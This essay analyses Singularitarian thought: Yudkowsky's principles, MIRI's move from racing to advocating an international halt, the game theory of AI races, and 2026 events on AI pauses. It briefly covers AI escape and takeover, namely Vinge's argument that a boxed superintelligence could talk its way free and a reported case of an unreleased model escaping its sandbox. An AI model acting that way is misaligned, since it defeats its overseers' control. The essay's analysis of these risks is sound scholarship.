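People may be able to influence which superhuman minds come into existence, even if they cannot foresee what those minds will do. Yudkowsky built the Singularitarian movement on this possibility. In an appendix to *The Plan to Singularity*, he called the art of choosing between futures "navigation" and contrasted it with futurism, which he thought focused too much on prediction.

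Navigation uses expected value. For each available action, a navigator multiplies the probability of every possible future by its value, adds up the results and picks the action with the highest total. In Yudkowsky's example, one action has a 30% chance of leading to a war fought with nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms) and a 50% chance of leading to a Singularity. Another action lowers these chances to 20% and 45%. If a Singularity is worth 100, a war −100 and anything else zero, the totals are 20 and 25, so the second action is better even though it makes a Singularity slightly less likely.

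Yudkowsky never did these calculations, because he thought rough estimates were enough. The important quantity is how much an action changes the probabilities, so it can make sense to work for a Singularity that will probably never happen, as long as the work makes it more likely.

He applied this reasoning to one event and offered no general theory of who shapes history. Attributing a claim about human influence to the whole movement is therefore partly an interpretation, and it fits Yudkowsky much better than Kurzweil.

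### What makes someone a Singularitarian

Yudkowsky published nine Singularitarian principles on 1 January 2000 and revised them in April 2001. Four of them (Singularity, Activism, Ultratechnology and Globalism) define a Singularitarian. The other five describe what most Singularitarians think, and a person can reject any of them and still be a Singularitarian.

Yudkowsky allowed Singularitarians to disagree about what the Singularity would be like. One might expect economic growth to end poverty, and another might expect every human to move into a computer the size of a planet. He thought they should still divide their efforts in about the same way. His later career is evidence against this, because he changed his plans completely when he changed his mind about how a superintelligence would behave.

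Activism requires a Singularitarian to act. Yudkowsky gave rough scores of 25% for helping when a chance comes along, 50% for looking for chances, and 80% for planning and creating them. A person has a reason to act only if they believe that a Singularity is possible, that it would be good, and that their work can make it more likely.

The sense of duty comes from a descriptive principle, Apotheosis, the hope of endless life and growth for every human being. Yudkowsky wrote that 150,000 people die every day and that he was working to stop it. He said there was "no evil I have to accept" on the grounds that nothing could be done about it. If a Singularity would end death and a person's work could bring it forward, more people die if that person does nothing. By the same reasoning, people have a duty to stop if their work turns out to make things worse.

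Ultratechnology is the principle that the Singularity is a natural event with a technological cause. Yudkowsky called an event natural if it happens because people make it happen, and destiny if it will happen whatever they do. Activism would be pointless if the Singularity were destiny. He accepted Singularitarians with religious motives, provided their beliefs didn't affect the engineering, but said that anyone whose real aim was to bring about Armageddon should call himself an "Armageddonist".

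Globalism requires a Singularitarian to want a Singularity for everyone. Yudkowsky compared this to being a libertarian, who has to favour liberty for the whole society but may do so for selfish reasons. The requirement excludes someone who wants to be the first uploaded mind and leave everyone else behind, but it allows someone who expects the Singularity to exterminate humanity, if she accepts that it will exterminate her too.

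Independence is one of two descriptive principles about how Singularitarians should think and work together. According to this principle, the Singularity is each person's own goal, and the last Singularitarian alive would carry on alone. If Alice funds Bob's plan and Bob hires Carol to write the software, nobody owes anyone gratitude or obedience, because all three are pursuing the same goal for themselves.

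Under "Intelligence", Yudkowsky argued that humans may be too young a species to know what they ought to aim for. He had learned so much in five years that he expected to be missing at least one more fundamental argument, and he concluded that a greater mind should settle the question. But someone who expects to be badly wrong about something also has good reason to avoid irreversible actions until he finds out what it is.

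### The case for going as fast as possible

The remaining principles, Solidarity and Nonsuppression, contain most of the argument about what to do. Solidarity is the case for speed, and it has five steps:

1. If humanity survives long enough, someone will build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, whatever safeguards are in place.
2. People can therefore choose only which comes first.
3. A superintelligence is the better choice, because it can have a conscience and a weapon cannot.
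4. Delay would leave the choice unchanged, condemn people now alive to die of old age, and drive the work into secret.
5. So humanity's best chance of survival is to create the Singularity as fast as possible.

The claim that someone will eventually build nanotechnology or AI is plausible, but it doesn't justify hurrying. If the chance is 1% a year, the event is almost certain within a thousand years but less than 10% likely in the next ten. The urgency came from Yudkowsky's forecast that nanotechnology would arrive around 2010 and AI, without extra effort, around 2020.

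Yudkowsky also drew on the lack of any sign of alien civilizations. If a species could survive forever with minds like ours, he argued, an older one would have filled the universe by now, so something must happen to all of them. But a species that built a superintelligence should be even better at spreading, and nobody has seen one of those either. He admitted that he couldn't think of any outcome that fitted the evidence.

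History also gives reason to doubt that humanity faces a simple choice between a superweapon and superintelligence. People built hydrogen bombs in the 1950s and have survived so far, so a superweapon need not destroy humanity. Yudkowsky answered that nuclear weapons have built-in limits that make war unlikely, and that nanoweapons would lack them. He may have been right about nanoweapons, but then his argument depends on one kind of weapon, which nobody has yet built.

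In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) gave a better reason for developing AI before nanotechnology. A safe AI would help people to control nanotechnology more than safe nanotechnology would help them to control AI. This is a good argument if the AI is safe, but building an unsafe AI first would only bring the disaster forward, and an AI that *can* have a conscience may not have one. This is the weakest point in the case for speed, and Yudkowsky later abandoned it.

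By his own figure of 150,000 deaths a day, a year's delay would mean about 55 million deaths, or 0.9% of the six billion people then alive. If the extra year reduced the risk of human extinction by more than about one percentage point, it would save more lives than were lost to the delay, even without counting future generations.

The value of delay then depends on whether people can use the time to make AI safer. In 2001, Yudkowsky raised the serious objection that faster computers reduce the skill needed to build an AI but not the understanding needed to make it safe. Waiting would therefore let less capable people build one. The objection is much weaker if governments can restrict computing power during the delay.

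In one passage he made a claim that his argument didn't need and that few people outside the movement would have accepted. He wrote that even if people knew any superintelligence would exterminate them, creating it might still be a goal that all of humanity could share, because dying to create something better was less pointless than dying of old age.

### Whether a ban only moves a technology elsewhere

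Nonsuppression is the principle that Singularitarians should not try to stop others from developing a technology. Yudkowsky opposed banning even nanotechnology, which he thought would inevitably lead to a short worldwide war.

He argued that a ban in the democracies would hand the technology to rogue states and terrorists, and that a campaign for a Nanotechnology Safety Act would end in a law against all advanced technology, including AI. He also thought that people know too little to judge which research is safe to stop, so suppressing technologies is like steering a car "by shooting out the tires".

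His other reason was a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by attacking but both lose if both attack. He supposed that for every person who loves AI and fears nanotechnology, someone else feels the reverse. If each tries to ban the other's technology, they waste their strength and less thoughtful people take over. The comparison fails if one of the technologies would kill everyone, because both sides would then die even if they tolerated each other.

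The record on displacement is mixed. After signing a treaty against biological weapons in 1972, the Soviet Union secretly ran the world's largest programme, as Yudkowsky would have predicted. In 2001 he also thought that a backlash might confine human cloning to secret projects in poor countries, but 25 years later nobody has shown that they have cloned a person. Companies and armies, however, have far more to gain from AI than almost anyone has from cloning.

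Yudkowsky distinguished stopping the spread of a technology, which he supported for nuclear weapons, from stopping its invention. He argued that a ban on developing AI or nanotechnology would fail if even one group ignored it. He mocked the computer scientist Bill Joy for writing that "we" must give up dangerous technologies, arguing that if "we" could do that, "we" could more easily end world hunger.

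But the movement itself was one source of displacement. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky told supporters to oppose regulation of AI and to evade it if it passed, if necessary by moving the project to Australia or China. He was right that some developers would leave, but he was partly predicting what people like himself would do.

The most detailed reply comes from his own organisation, MIRI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2026 conference paper, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues accept much of the point about displacement. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by the United States and China that nobody enforced elsewhere might last a couple of years. They conclude that a halt has to cover every country, under a coalition led by the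 two powers.

Their plan relies on controlling chips, because training an advanced AI takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that few companies can make. The coalition would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

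This only partly answers Yudkowsky's old worry that computers would go on improving during a ban. Better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, which is much harder to inspect than a building full of hardware. They admit that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement and that advances in AI could make it less effective. Displacement is a strong objection to a ban in one country, but the harder question for a worldwide ban is whether governments would agree to it and keep to it.

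### From haste to a halt

Yudkowsky's recommendations changed three times, and each time he gave up a different premise:

| Period | What to do | What he had come to believe |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Build superintelligence quickly | Greater intelligence brings greater morality |
| 2001 | Build Friendly AI quickly | Designers have to make an AI benevolent |
| From late 2002 | Work out how to make AI safe before building it | Being ahead of rivals doesn't make a project safe |
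| 2023 | Stop everyone from building it | Researchers won't solve the problem in time, but governments might act |

The original faith in intelligence rested on an argument that Yudkowsky later refuted in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. The argument was that if nothing has value, all choices are equally good, so a person can ignore that possibility and act as though something has value. The next step was that humans have failed to discover what has value, but a superintelligence could, so building one must be right. This leaves out a third possibility, that some things matter to people but a superintelligence has no reason to care about them. Yudkowsky had assumed that any mind that worked out what was right would feel compelled to do it.

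When he gave up that assumption, he added safety to the plan without slowing it down. In 2001 he expected making an AI friendly to take less than a tenth as much programming as the rest of the project, so a careful team would lose little time to a careless one. He also expected the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, and he advised supporters to speed up the technology they preferred, a policy he called "selective support".

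Late in 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky realised that his earlier AI designs could have killed everyone if anyone had built them. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, a 2008 essay, he recalled seeing that "I was not being graded on a curve". A project could be the most careful in the world and still have that result. He compared the situation to a minefield, where a good excuse for stepping on unknown ground doesn't stop a mine from going off.

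Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, objected in the comments that solving safety would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who insisted on solving it first would lose the race. Another commenter replied that there was no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner. Both were right, because holding back keeps a careful team from causing a disaster but doesn't stop anyone else from causing one. If nobody can solve safety before someone builds the AI, a team that refuses to take the risk has to persuade everyone else to stop.

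MIRI eventually reached this conclusion. In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) said that its technical research had largely failed by 2020 and that the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. It also said that politicians and the public had taken warnings of extinction more seriously than it had predicted. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives the same two reasons for the change: less hope for a technical solution and relatively more for an agreement between governments.

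MIRI thought policy was very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of. By the end of 2024, it was calling an extinction-scale catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments suspended frontier research (MIRI, 2024). Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, was still discussing an international agreement in May 2026, on Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026).

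One reader of the strategy update doubted that the failure of past research proved much, since perhaps only ten to twenty people had tried original approaches to the problem. This is a fair objection to the claim that the problem is too hard to solve. It weakens the case for a halt less, because a halt would give more people time to try.

MIRI's new policy contradicts Nonsuppression and the claim that delay is useless, but MIRI still hopes that humanity will eventually build superintelligence. Its strategy update describes a future in which that never happens as "an enormous tragedy". Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer people to enhance human intelligence first, then let the smarter humans work out how to make AI safe.

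### Self-direction and the Singularitarian Stance

The Extropians, from whom Yudkowsky took the word "Singularitarian", had a different idea of human influence, centred on the individual. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) wrote that Extropians would decide for themselves whether to change their bodies and minds, weigh the risks, and improve the world by example and persuasion. He rejected plans for a perfect society and preferred many small experiments at once.

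Like Yudkowsky, More disliked waiting. For him, "practical optimism" meant acting to create a better future, in contrast to the passive faith that God, the state or visitors from space would provide one. In *Principles of Extropy*, More (2003) also denied that extropy, his word for intelligence, order and the capacity to improve, was a real force. Like Ultratechnology, this view leaves it to people to create a better future.

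Self-direction works well for a person who tries an experimental drug, because she bears most of the risk, but badly for superintelligence, where one laboratory's experiment could kill people who never agreed to it. Max More thought that people who want their own choices respected must respect other people's. An Extropian could therefore object both to a government that bans AI and to a company that builds dangerous AI.

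A later version of Singularitarianism starts from that danger. In Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, the futurist David Wood defines the position by six beliefs about AGI: it is possible, it could arrive within a few decades, it would change human life fundamentally, it would be very hard to control, it could have terrible results, and it could have wonderful ones.

Wood rejects the idea that a superintelligence would automatically be ethical, for four reasons. Clever people are often unethical. An AGI might reach ethical conclusions fatal to humans, much as builders give little thought to an ant colony. The AGI people build may have defects, and its makers may have programmed it to ignore its own better judgement.

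None of the six beliefs requires anyone to want a Singularity soon. The leaders of MIRI could accept all six, so they are still Singularitarians in Wood's sense.

Wood concludes that people should act to prevent harm before an AGI exists, since afterwards humans would have no more chance against it than chimpanzees would have of displacing humans. This follows if the change is sudden, but in a slow takeoff people could also correct early systems as they learned from them. Acting early also means acting with less knowledge. The British scholar David Collingridge pointed out in 1980 that a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows what its effects will be.

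### Whose choice it is

Yudkowsky's globalism meant that everyone should share in the Singularity, but it gave the average person no say in whether to take the risk. He didn't expect everyone to choose it. The safest path in *The Plan to Singularity* needed rich supporters in Silicon Valley, willing programmers and no interference from politicians. It also relied on almost nobody outside a technology-loving minority hearing about the plan and believing it. Yudkowsky doubted that such secrecy was possible, so he thought the ethical question of leaving out "the average guy" was somewhat moot.

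Even the small group would give up control once it succeeded. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky imagined a "Sysop", an AI that would run the solar system like a computer's operating system and step in only to prevent people from harming one another. It might offer each human a six-billionth share of the solar system. But he insisted that the programmers had no right to decide whether there should be a Sysop. The AI would decide, based on the moral principles it had learned and facts that people might not know.

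In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligence that sets up better rules for the world, fades into the background and finally vanishes when people no longer need it. He wanted people to steer their own lives, but they would do so in a world that a few programmers and a machine had arranged.

An international halt would involve many more people, through their governments, but would not give them an equal voice. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, the United States and China would be the first members of the governing council because they have the most power over AI. A citizen of Kenya or Brazil would have little more say over a halt than over a laboratory in California. But she could still argue for a different decision later, a chance she would lose if a superintelligence went wrong.

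A small group can also have a large influence without controlling the result. In 2023 Sam Altman wrote that he thought Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, by getting people interested in it and helping DeepMind find funding. If Altman is even partly right, Yudkowsky achieved the goal he had in 2000 about two decades after abandoning it.

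## Whether the Singularity can be inevitable and still be shaped

Anyone who calls the Singularity inevitable and also asks people to work for it seems to contradict themselves, because the work is pointless if the Singularity will happen anyway. Yudkowsky avoided the problem by denying that the Singularity was inevitable. Vinge and Kurzweil both wrote as if it were inevitable and still gave advice.

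Ancient Greek philosophers debated this puzzle as the "idle argument", in which a sick man reasons that fate has already settled whether he will recover, so he need not call a doctor. The Stoic Chrysippus replied that the man may be fated to recover by calling the doctor. An event can be certain partly because people will act to bring it about.

"Inevitable" can mean almost sure to happen, which leaves room for action. A grandmaster is almost sure to beat a beginner, but only if she moves her pieces. The word can also mean destined in Yudkowsky's sense, like an eclipse, which will happen whatever anyone does.

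### Competition and destiny

Vinge argued in 1993 that if the Singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understands the threat and is terrified of it. He reasoned that every advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law against such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

He thought competition would also defeat safety measures. Rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would make it less capable than an unrestricted one, so developers would prefer the more dangerous kind. He thought confinement would fail too, because a mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set it free.

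The argument explains well why companies keep taking the next small step, because each step benefits them. It explains the last step less well, because a machine its makers can't control gives them no lasting advantage. A developer who knew where control would fail would therefore have a selfish reason to stop before that point. Competition leads to disaster mainly when developers don't know where the point is, or disagree about it. The argument also depends on "someone else" being able to do the work, which is less certain if only a few companies can afford it.

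Vinge's claim was conditional, and he took seriously the possibility that the condition would fail. He wrote that if single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the computers of 1992 might be ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a human brain. In that case, hardware would stop improving before any machine "woke up".

After arguing that nobody could prevent the Singularity, Vinge added, "And yet ... we are the initiators." He wrote that small things trigger even the largest avalanche, and that people are free to set the initial conditions, although they may not know which nudge is the right one. He suggested putting more effort into "intelligence amplification", which means using computers to make people more capable, for example by letting teams of humans and machines enter chess tournaments. He had hoped to conclude that this route was clearly safer than AI, but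 he could not. He thought evolution had made humans regard competition as deadly, and that amplifying a few of them might create "a rather sinister elite".

Kurzweil bases the Singularity's inevitability on his law of accelerating returns, not on competition, so his claim has all the weaknesses of a historical law. Fisher and Severini quote him calling the Singularity our "destiny" in 2001. But in *The Singularity Is Near* he left a good deal for people to decide. He thought only a worldwide totalitarian system could stop technological progress, but he favoured giving up particular dangerous applications. In October 2005 he wrote a newspaper article with Bill Joy, whom Yudkowsky had mocked for wanting to give up whole technologies. The article condemned the American government for publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. Kurzweil would have had no reason to write it if he had thought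 the outcome was settled.

### How sure a believer has to be

Fisher and Severini distinguish strong from weak transformationalists by how sure they are that AI will transform society. The strong camp is certain of it and includes Vinge, Kurzweil, Sam Altman and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. Bostrom belongs to the weak camp.

The distinction is useful, but Vinge's "if" makes him a poor fit for the strong category. The distinction also leaves out whether anyone can affect the result. Someone who gives a 30% chance to an asteroid strike that nobody can prevent is unsure it will happen but can't change whether it does. An engineer, on the other hand, may be 99% sure that her company will build AGI because she intends to see that it does. We therefore can't infer from believers' confidence whether they think action is pointless, and have to ask separately what power they think people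 have.

Fisher and Severini also argue that the weak position implicitly depends on the strong one. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments about timing and relied instead on surveys of experts to conclude that human-level machine intelligence was likely by mid-century. Fisher and Severini reply that Singularitarian ideas were so common among AI researchers that they probably shaped the answers. In the survey Bostrom ran with the philosopher Vincent Müller, only 31% of those invited took part, and about 68% of participants came from conferences that its creators had organised.

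These are real defects, but they don't show that the respondents had learned their forecasts from Singularitarians. One of the conferences was about the philosophy and theory of AI, and many people there were critical of claims of easy progress. Müller and Bostrom also surveyed members of the Greek AI association and a list of the most-cited AI researchers. Both groups gave a median date of 2050 for even odds of human-level machine intelligence, compared with 2040 for all respondents. Leaving out the conferences moves the forecast ten years later, which is still mid-century. Fisher and Severini's suspicion is reasonable, but confirming it would have required asking the experts for their reasons, and a forecast taken from Kurzweil could still be right.

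### Whether, when, in what order and how

A person who is certain to die can still influence when and how. In the same way, a Singularitarian can treat four things as fixed or open: whether the Singularity happens, when it happens, in what order the technologies arrive, and how it turns out for people. Three positions compare as follows:

| | Kurzweil | Vinge in 1993 | MIRI today |
|---|---|---|---|
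| Whether it happens | Fixed | Fixed, if it is possible | Open |
| When | Nearly fixed, 2045 | Open within limits, probably 2005 to 2030 | Open, and later is better |
| In what order | Mostly follows the curves | Open: AI or amplified humans first | Open: smarter humans should come first |
| How it turns out | Open | Partly open | Almost certainly fatal if built soon |

Kurzweil thinks people cannot stop the Singularity but can influence what it is like. MIRI's leaders think people could stop it, but could do little to make it go well if it came soon.

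Order is the easiest of the four to overlook, and it may also be the easiest to change. Bostrom has long recommended "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Suppose a dangerous AI is ten years away and reliable methods for controlling it are fifteen years away, leaving the world unprotected for five years. If researchers finish the safety work three years sooner and governments delay the AI by two, both arrive in year twelve. The AI has only been delayed, so the Singularity might be just as certain as before.

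### How expecting a race can start one

Fisher and Severini end by warning that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was. Those who think someone is bound to build it, and that being first is a great advantage, will try to build it first.

They support this with little more than Vinge's reasoning about competition, but there is at least one good example. In a 2015 email to Elon Musk, which a lawsuit later made public, Altman wrote that humanity almost definitely couldn't be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, someone other than Google should do it first. The two men helped found OpenAI later that year, and its success drew other companies into the field.

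But belief in inevitability is not enough by itself. Someone who thinks others will build AGI anyway could save the money and wait. Companies would compete to sell better AI even if none of them had heard of the Singularity.

A simple example shows when expectation alone can drive a race. Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to race or to hold back until AI is safer. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's:

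| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 7 |
| **A races** | 7, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both developers do best if both hold back, which gives each a payoff of 10. A developer who races alone gets only 7, because the winner also has to live with an unsafe AI, and the one who holds back gets 0. If both race, each gets 3. So A should hold back if it expects B to hold back, and race if it expects B to race.

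The result therefore depends on what each expects the other to do. If A thinks there is a 40% chance that B will race, holding back is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, and racing is worth 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 3 = 5.4. If A puts the chance at 60%, holding back is worth 4 and racing 4.6. Above the tipping point of 50%, A races, B sees this and races too, and each then has proof that it was right about the other. Both end up with 3, although neither wanted a race.

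A credible agreement solves this problem. If each developer can convince the other that it will hold back, neither has any reason to break the agreement, and nobody needs to punish anyone.

Now suppose that racing alone brings 13, because the winner takes the whole market and the danger is small:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 13 |
| **A races** | 13, 0 | 3, 3 |

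Each developer now does better by racing, whatever the other does, since 13 beats 10 and 3 beats 0. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Yudkowsky invoked against bans. A promise from B no longer helps, because the more firmly A believes it, the higher the payoff A expects from breaking its own promise. The developers need to back their promises with a penalty for racing. Any penalty greater than 3 is enough, because racing then yields less than 10 if the other developer holds back and less than 0 if the other races.

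The tables differ only in how much a developer gains by winning alone, which depends largely on how dangerous it thinks the AI would be. Evidence of danger can therefore turn the second situation into the first. But A doesn't know B's payoffs. A may be racing only out of fear while suspecting that B would race in any case.

Restraint is harder with more developers. If one racer is enough to make restraint fail, and each rival is 90% likely to hold back, then developer A can be 90% confident that nobody else will race when it has one rival, but only 48% confident when it has seven. With seven rivals, A should race even though each of them is probably trustworthy.

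A race that began out of fear can continue after the fear is gone. Many scientists joined the American atomic bomb project because they thought Germany was building a bomb. Late in 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned that Germany had no serious bomb program and left the project. Almost all his colleagues stayed, because by then they had other reasons to finish the bomb, including the war with Japan.

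### Accelerating, steering and stopping

The people who most want to speed up AI development today call themselves effective accelerationists, or "e/acc". The physicist Guillaume Verdon and several pseudonymous writers started the movement on Twitter in 2022. They argue that life and intelligence spread because they are good at capturing and using energy, that physics therefore favours a growing civilisation, and that people should help this growth continue.

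The idle argument is a bigger problem for effective accelerationists than for Kurzweil. If physics guaranteed growth, growth would need no supporters. Effective accelerationists campaign against regulation, so they must believe that regulators could stop growth, which means physics doesn't guarantee it. A physical tendency is also no reason to help it along. People call the fire brigade when a house is burning, even though the fire increases entropy.

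Their practical arguments are better. One is that delay means more deaths, as Yudkowsky also argued when he wanted to go fast. The investor Marc Andreessen, who supports the movement, says that some who warn about AI are "self-interested opportunists", heads of companies who want rules that protect them from new competitors. This criticism can be true of a licensing system, which rich companies can satisfy more easily, but it applies less to a cap on the most powerful models, which restricts the leading companies first. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and two colleagues proposed exempting anyone whose models fall below a high capability threshold.

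Some developers also see little danger. Richard Socher runs Recursive, a $4.65 billion startup that is trying to build self-improving AI. In *Richard Socher's startup is teaching AI to build itself* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he dismisses the warnings as "very creative sci-fi scenarios" that people sometimes disguise as research. The second table applies to a developer who believes this, and reassurance from rivals will not slow such a developer down.

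Those who want to steer AI and those who want to stop it, like MIRI, need many of the same tools, including ways to measure how capable a model is, check what rivals are doing, and penalize cheating. When a model reaches the capability limit, those who want to steer AI would let developers continue once they have shown that their safeguards work, while MIRI wants a halt that lasts until the science is much better. If nobody can produce good enough safeguards, both policies stop development at that limit.

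OpenAI has moved some way along this range. In 2023 its leaders argued for building superintelligence because it would make the world much better, and because stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", which might still fail. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), the company still calls it imperative to build smarter AI, but wants limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes the statement's line that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control. OpenAI can only say this if it thinks that not building superintelligence is possible.

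### Restraint in 2026

This year brought the first real evidence on whether AI companies can hold back. In June, Anthropic asked AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models begin to build their successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). In July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) describes it as a request for tools to slow AI if needed, which is less than a request to slow it now. Some signatories were senior executives at competing companies (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*).

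OpenAI then paused its frontier training. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had done so after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where developers test a model. In its November statement, OpenAI said that a pause had come "at a real competitive cost" but dated it to September, so there may have been two pauses.

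This counts against the simplest version of Vinge's argument, in which nobody ever gives up an advantage. It does little to weaken the long-run version, because the pause was short and covered one company. Still, a pause that requires a real sacrifice can give rivals evidence that a promise cannot, since a company that cared only about winning would be less willing to make that sacrifice. The evidence is weaker if the company gave up little. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, so a suspicious rival might wonder whether the company simply needed the chips. At a staff meeting that month, Altman also discussed a voluntary joint pause with other companies.

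The companies describe their situation in the same terms as the first table. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told MIT Technology Review that laboratories want to slow down, but that any laboratory that does so alone risks handing control of the future to one that doesn't. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race, Proposes Shared Progress Metric* (2026) summarises the interview. If he is right about what the other laboratories want, an agreement they could all trust might be enough to get them to slow down.

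To make one possible, Pachocki proposed that companies compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that on average gives the correct next piece a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of ten, and lower scores are better. OpenAI published its scores, and Anthropic later shared information about its own. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientific officer, objected that perplexity doesn't track everything a model can do and that companies can manipulate it. It might also lead them to focus more on the later stages of training, which can make a model more useful without improving its predictions of text. A limit based on perplexity alone could then leave each company suspecting the others of evading it.

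On a podcast released on 6 December, Altman called for limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself. He said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", and was not very confident that starting full self-improvement would go well for people. He called himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist" who had found this conclusion hard to accept. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is Near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he called on governments to set the limits, while *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he asked AI companies to agree on them. The difference matters because companies can reassure one another, but only governments can seriously penalize a developer that would race regardless. Altman doesn't expect the limits to last forever, because he thinks people will get smarter too.

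OpenAI's proposal leaves out what would make it work against such a developer. As Constantin points out, it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Meanwhile, the feedback loop that Altman wants to limit is already helping his competitors. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the laboratory, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent progress. He meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, so a limit would have to specify how much of that help is allowed.

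Scientists have voluntarily paused research before. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied until a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules the following February. The pause delayed the work and made it safer, but didn't prevent it. It was also much easier to keep than a pause in AI would be, since it lasted only months and almost no company had money at stake.

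Governments have begun to talk as well. Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States and China had announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control". The American Treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements issued after the talks.

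If both governments are racing mainly out of fear, even vague statements like these could help by giving each some reason to think the other would rather hold back. But a government that planned to race would say the same things. The incident channel may be more useful, since it could regularly inform each side about the other's accidents, though not about how fast the other is going.

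## How the movement's predictions have fared

A forecast about technology usually combines several predictions. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil expected the computers of 2019 to run on three-dimensional lattices of carbon nanotubes and to translate conversations between languages. Translation apps were available by then, but computers were not built from nanotube lattices. A forecaster can be right about the general direction of change and wrong about a particular technology, the mechanism behind it or the date, so a single overall score doesn't show which parts of a forecast were right. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) sorts predictions into types before judging them, and uses Kurzweil's book as one of five case studies.

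### The main dates

Dates are a fair test of Kurzweil, because timing is what he set out to get right. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he says he began studying rates of change because many technology businesses build what they intended but bring it out at the wrong time. The movement's best-known dates have fared as follows:

| Forecast | Made in | Result by December 2026 |
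|---|---|---|
| Vinge: superhuman intelligence within thirty years | 1993 | Failed in 2023 |
| Vinge: not before 2005 or after 2030 | 1993 | Right so far, four years left |
| Yudkowsky: Singularity in 2010, if work began soon | 2000 | Failed |
| Yudkowsky: nanotechnology around 2010 | 2000 | Failed |
| Kurzweil: life expectancy rising by over a year per year by 2011 | 2001 | Failed |
| Kurzweil: human-level AI by 2029 | 1999 | Open, looks close |
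| Kurzweil: Singularity in 2045 | 2005 | Open |

Vinge wrote that people would have the "technological means" to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and a defender could argue that the large neural networks of 2023 qualify. But he also expected the human era to end shortly afterwards, and it hasn't. His window of 2005 to 2030 is a weaker claim because it covers 25 years, and it may still prove right.

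Yudkowsky announced *The Plan to Singularity* on 1 January 2000 with a target date of 2010, "assuming we get started soon". The Singularity Institute opened that July but never built the AI he had described, so he could say that the condition wasn't met. Such a loose condition makes the date hard to test, but it doesn't excuse his mistaken fear of an earlier war fought with nanotechnology. The plan's longest section dealt with what to do if nanotechnology came before AI, yet powerful AI came first and nobody has built the weapons he feared.

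Kurzweil's least accurate date concerns ageing. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and that within a decade it would be rising by more than a year every year. Anyone who lived that long could then expect to keep living. American life expectancy was actually rising by about 0.2 years a year at the time. Over the 15 years to 2016, he moved the date back by 18 years, to 2029.

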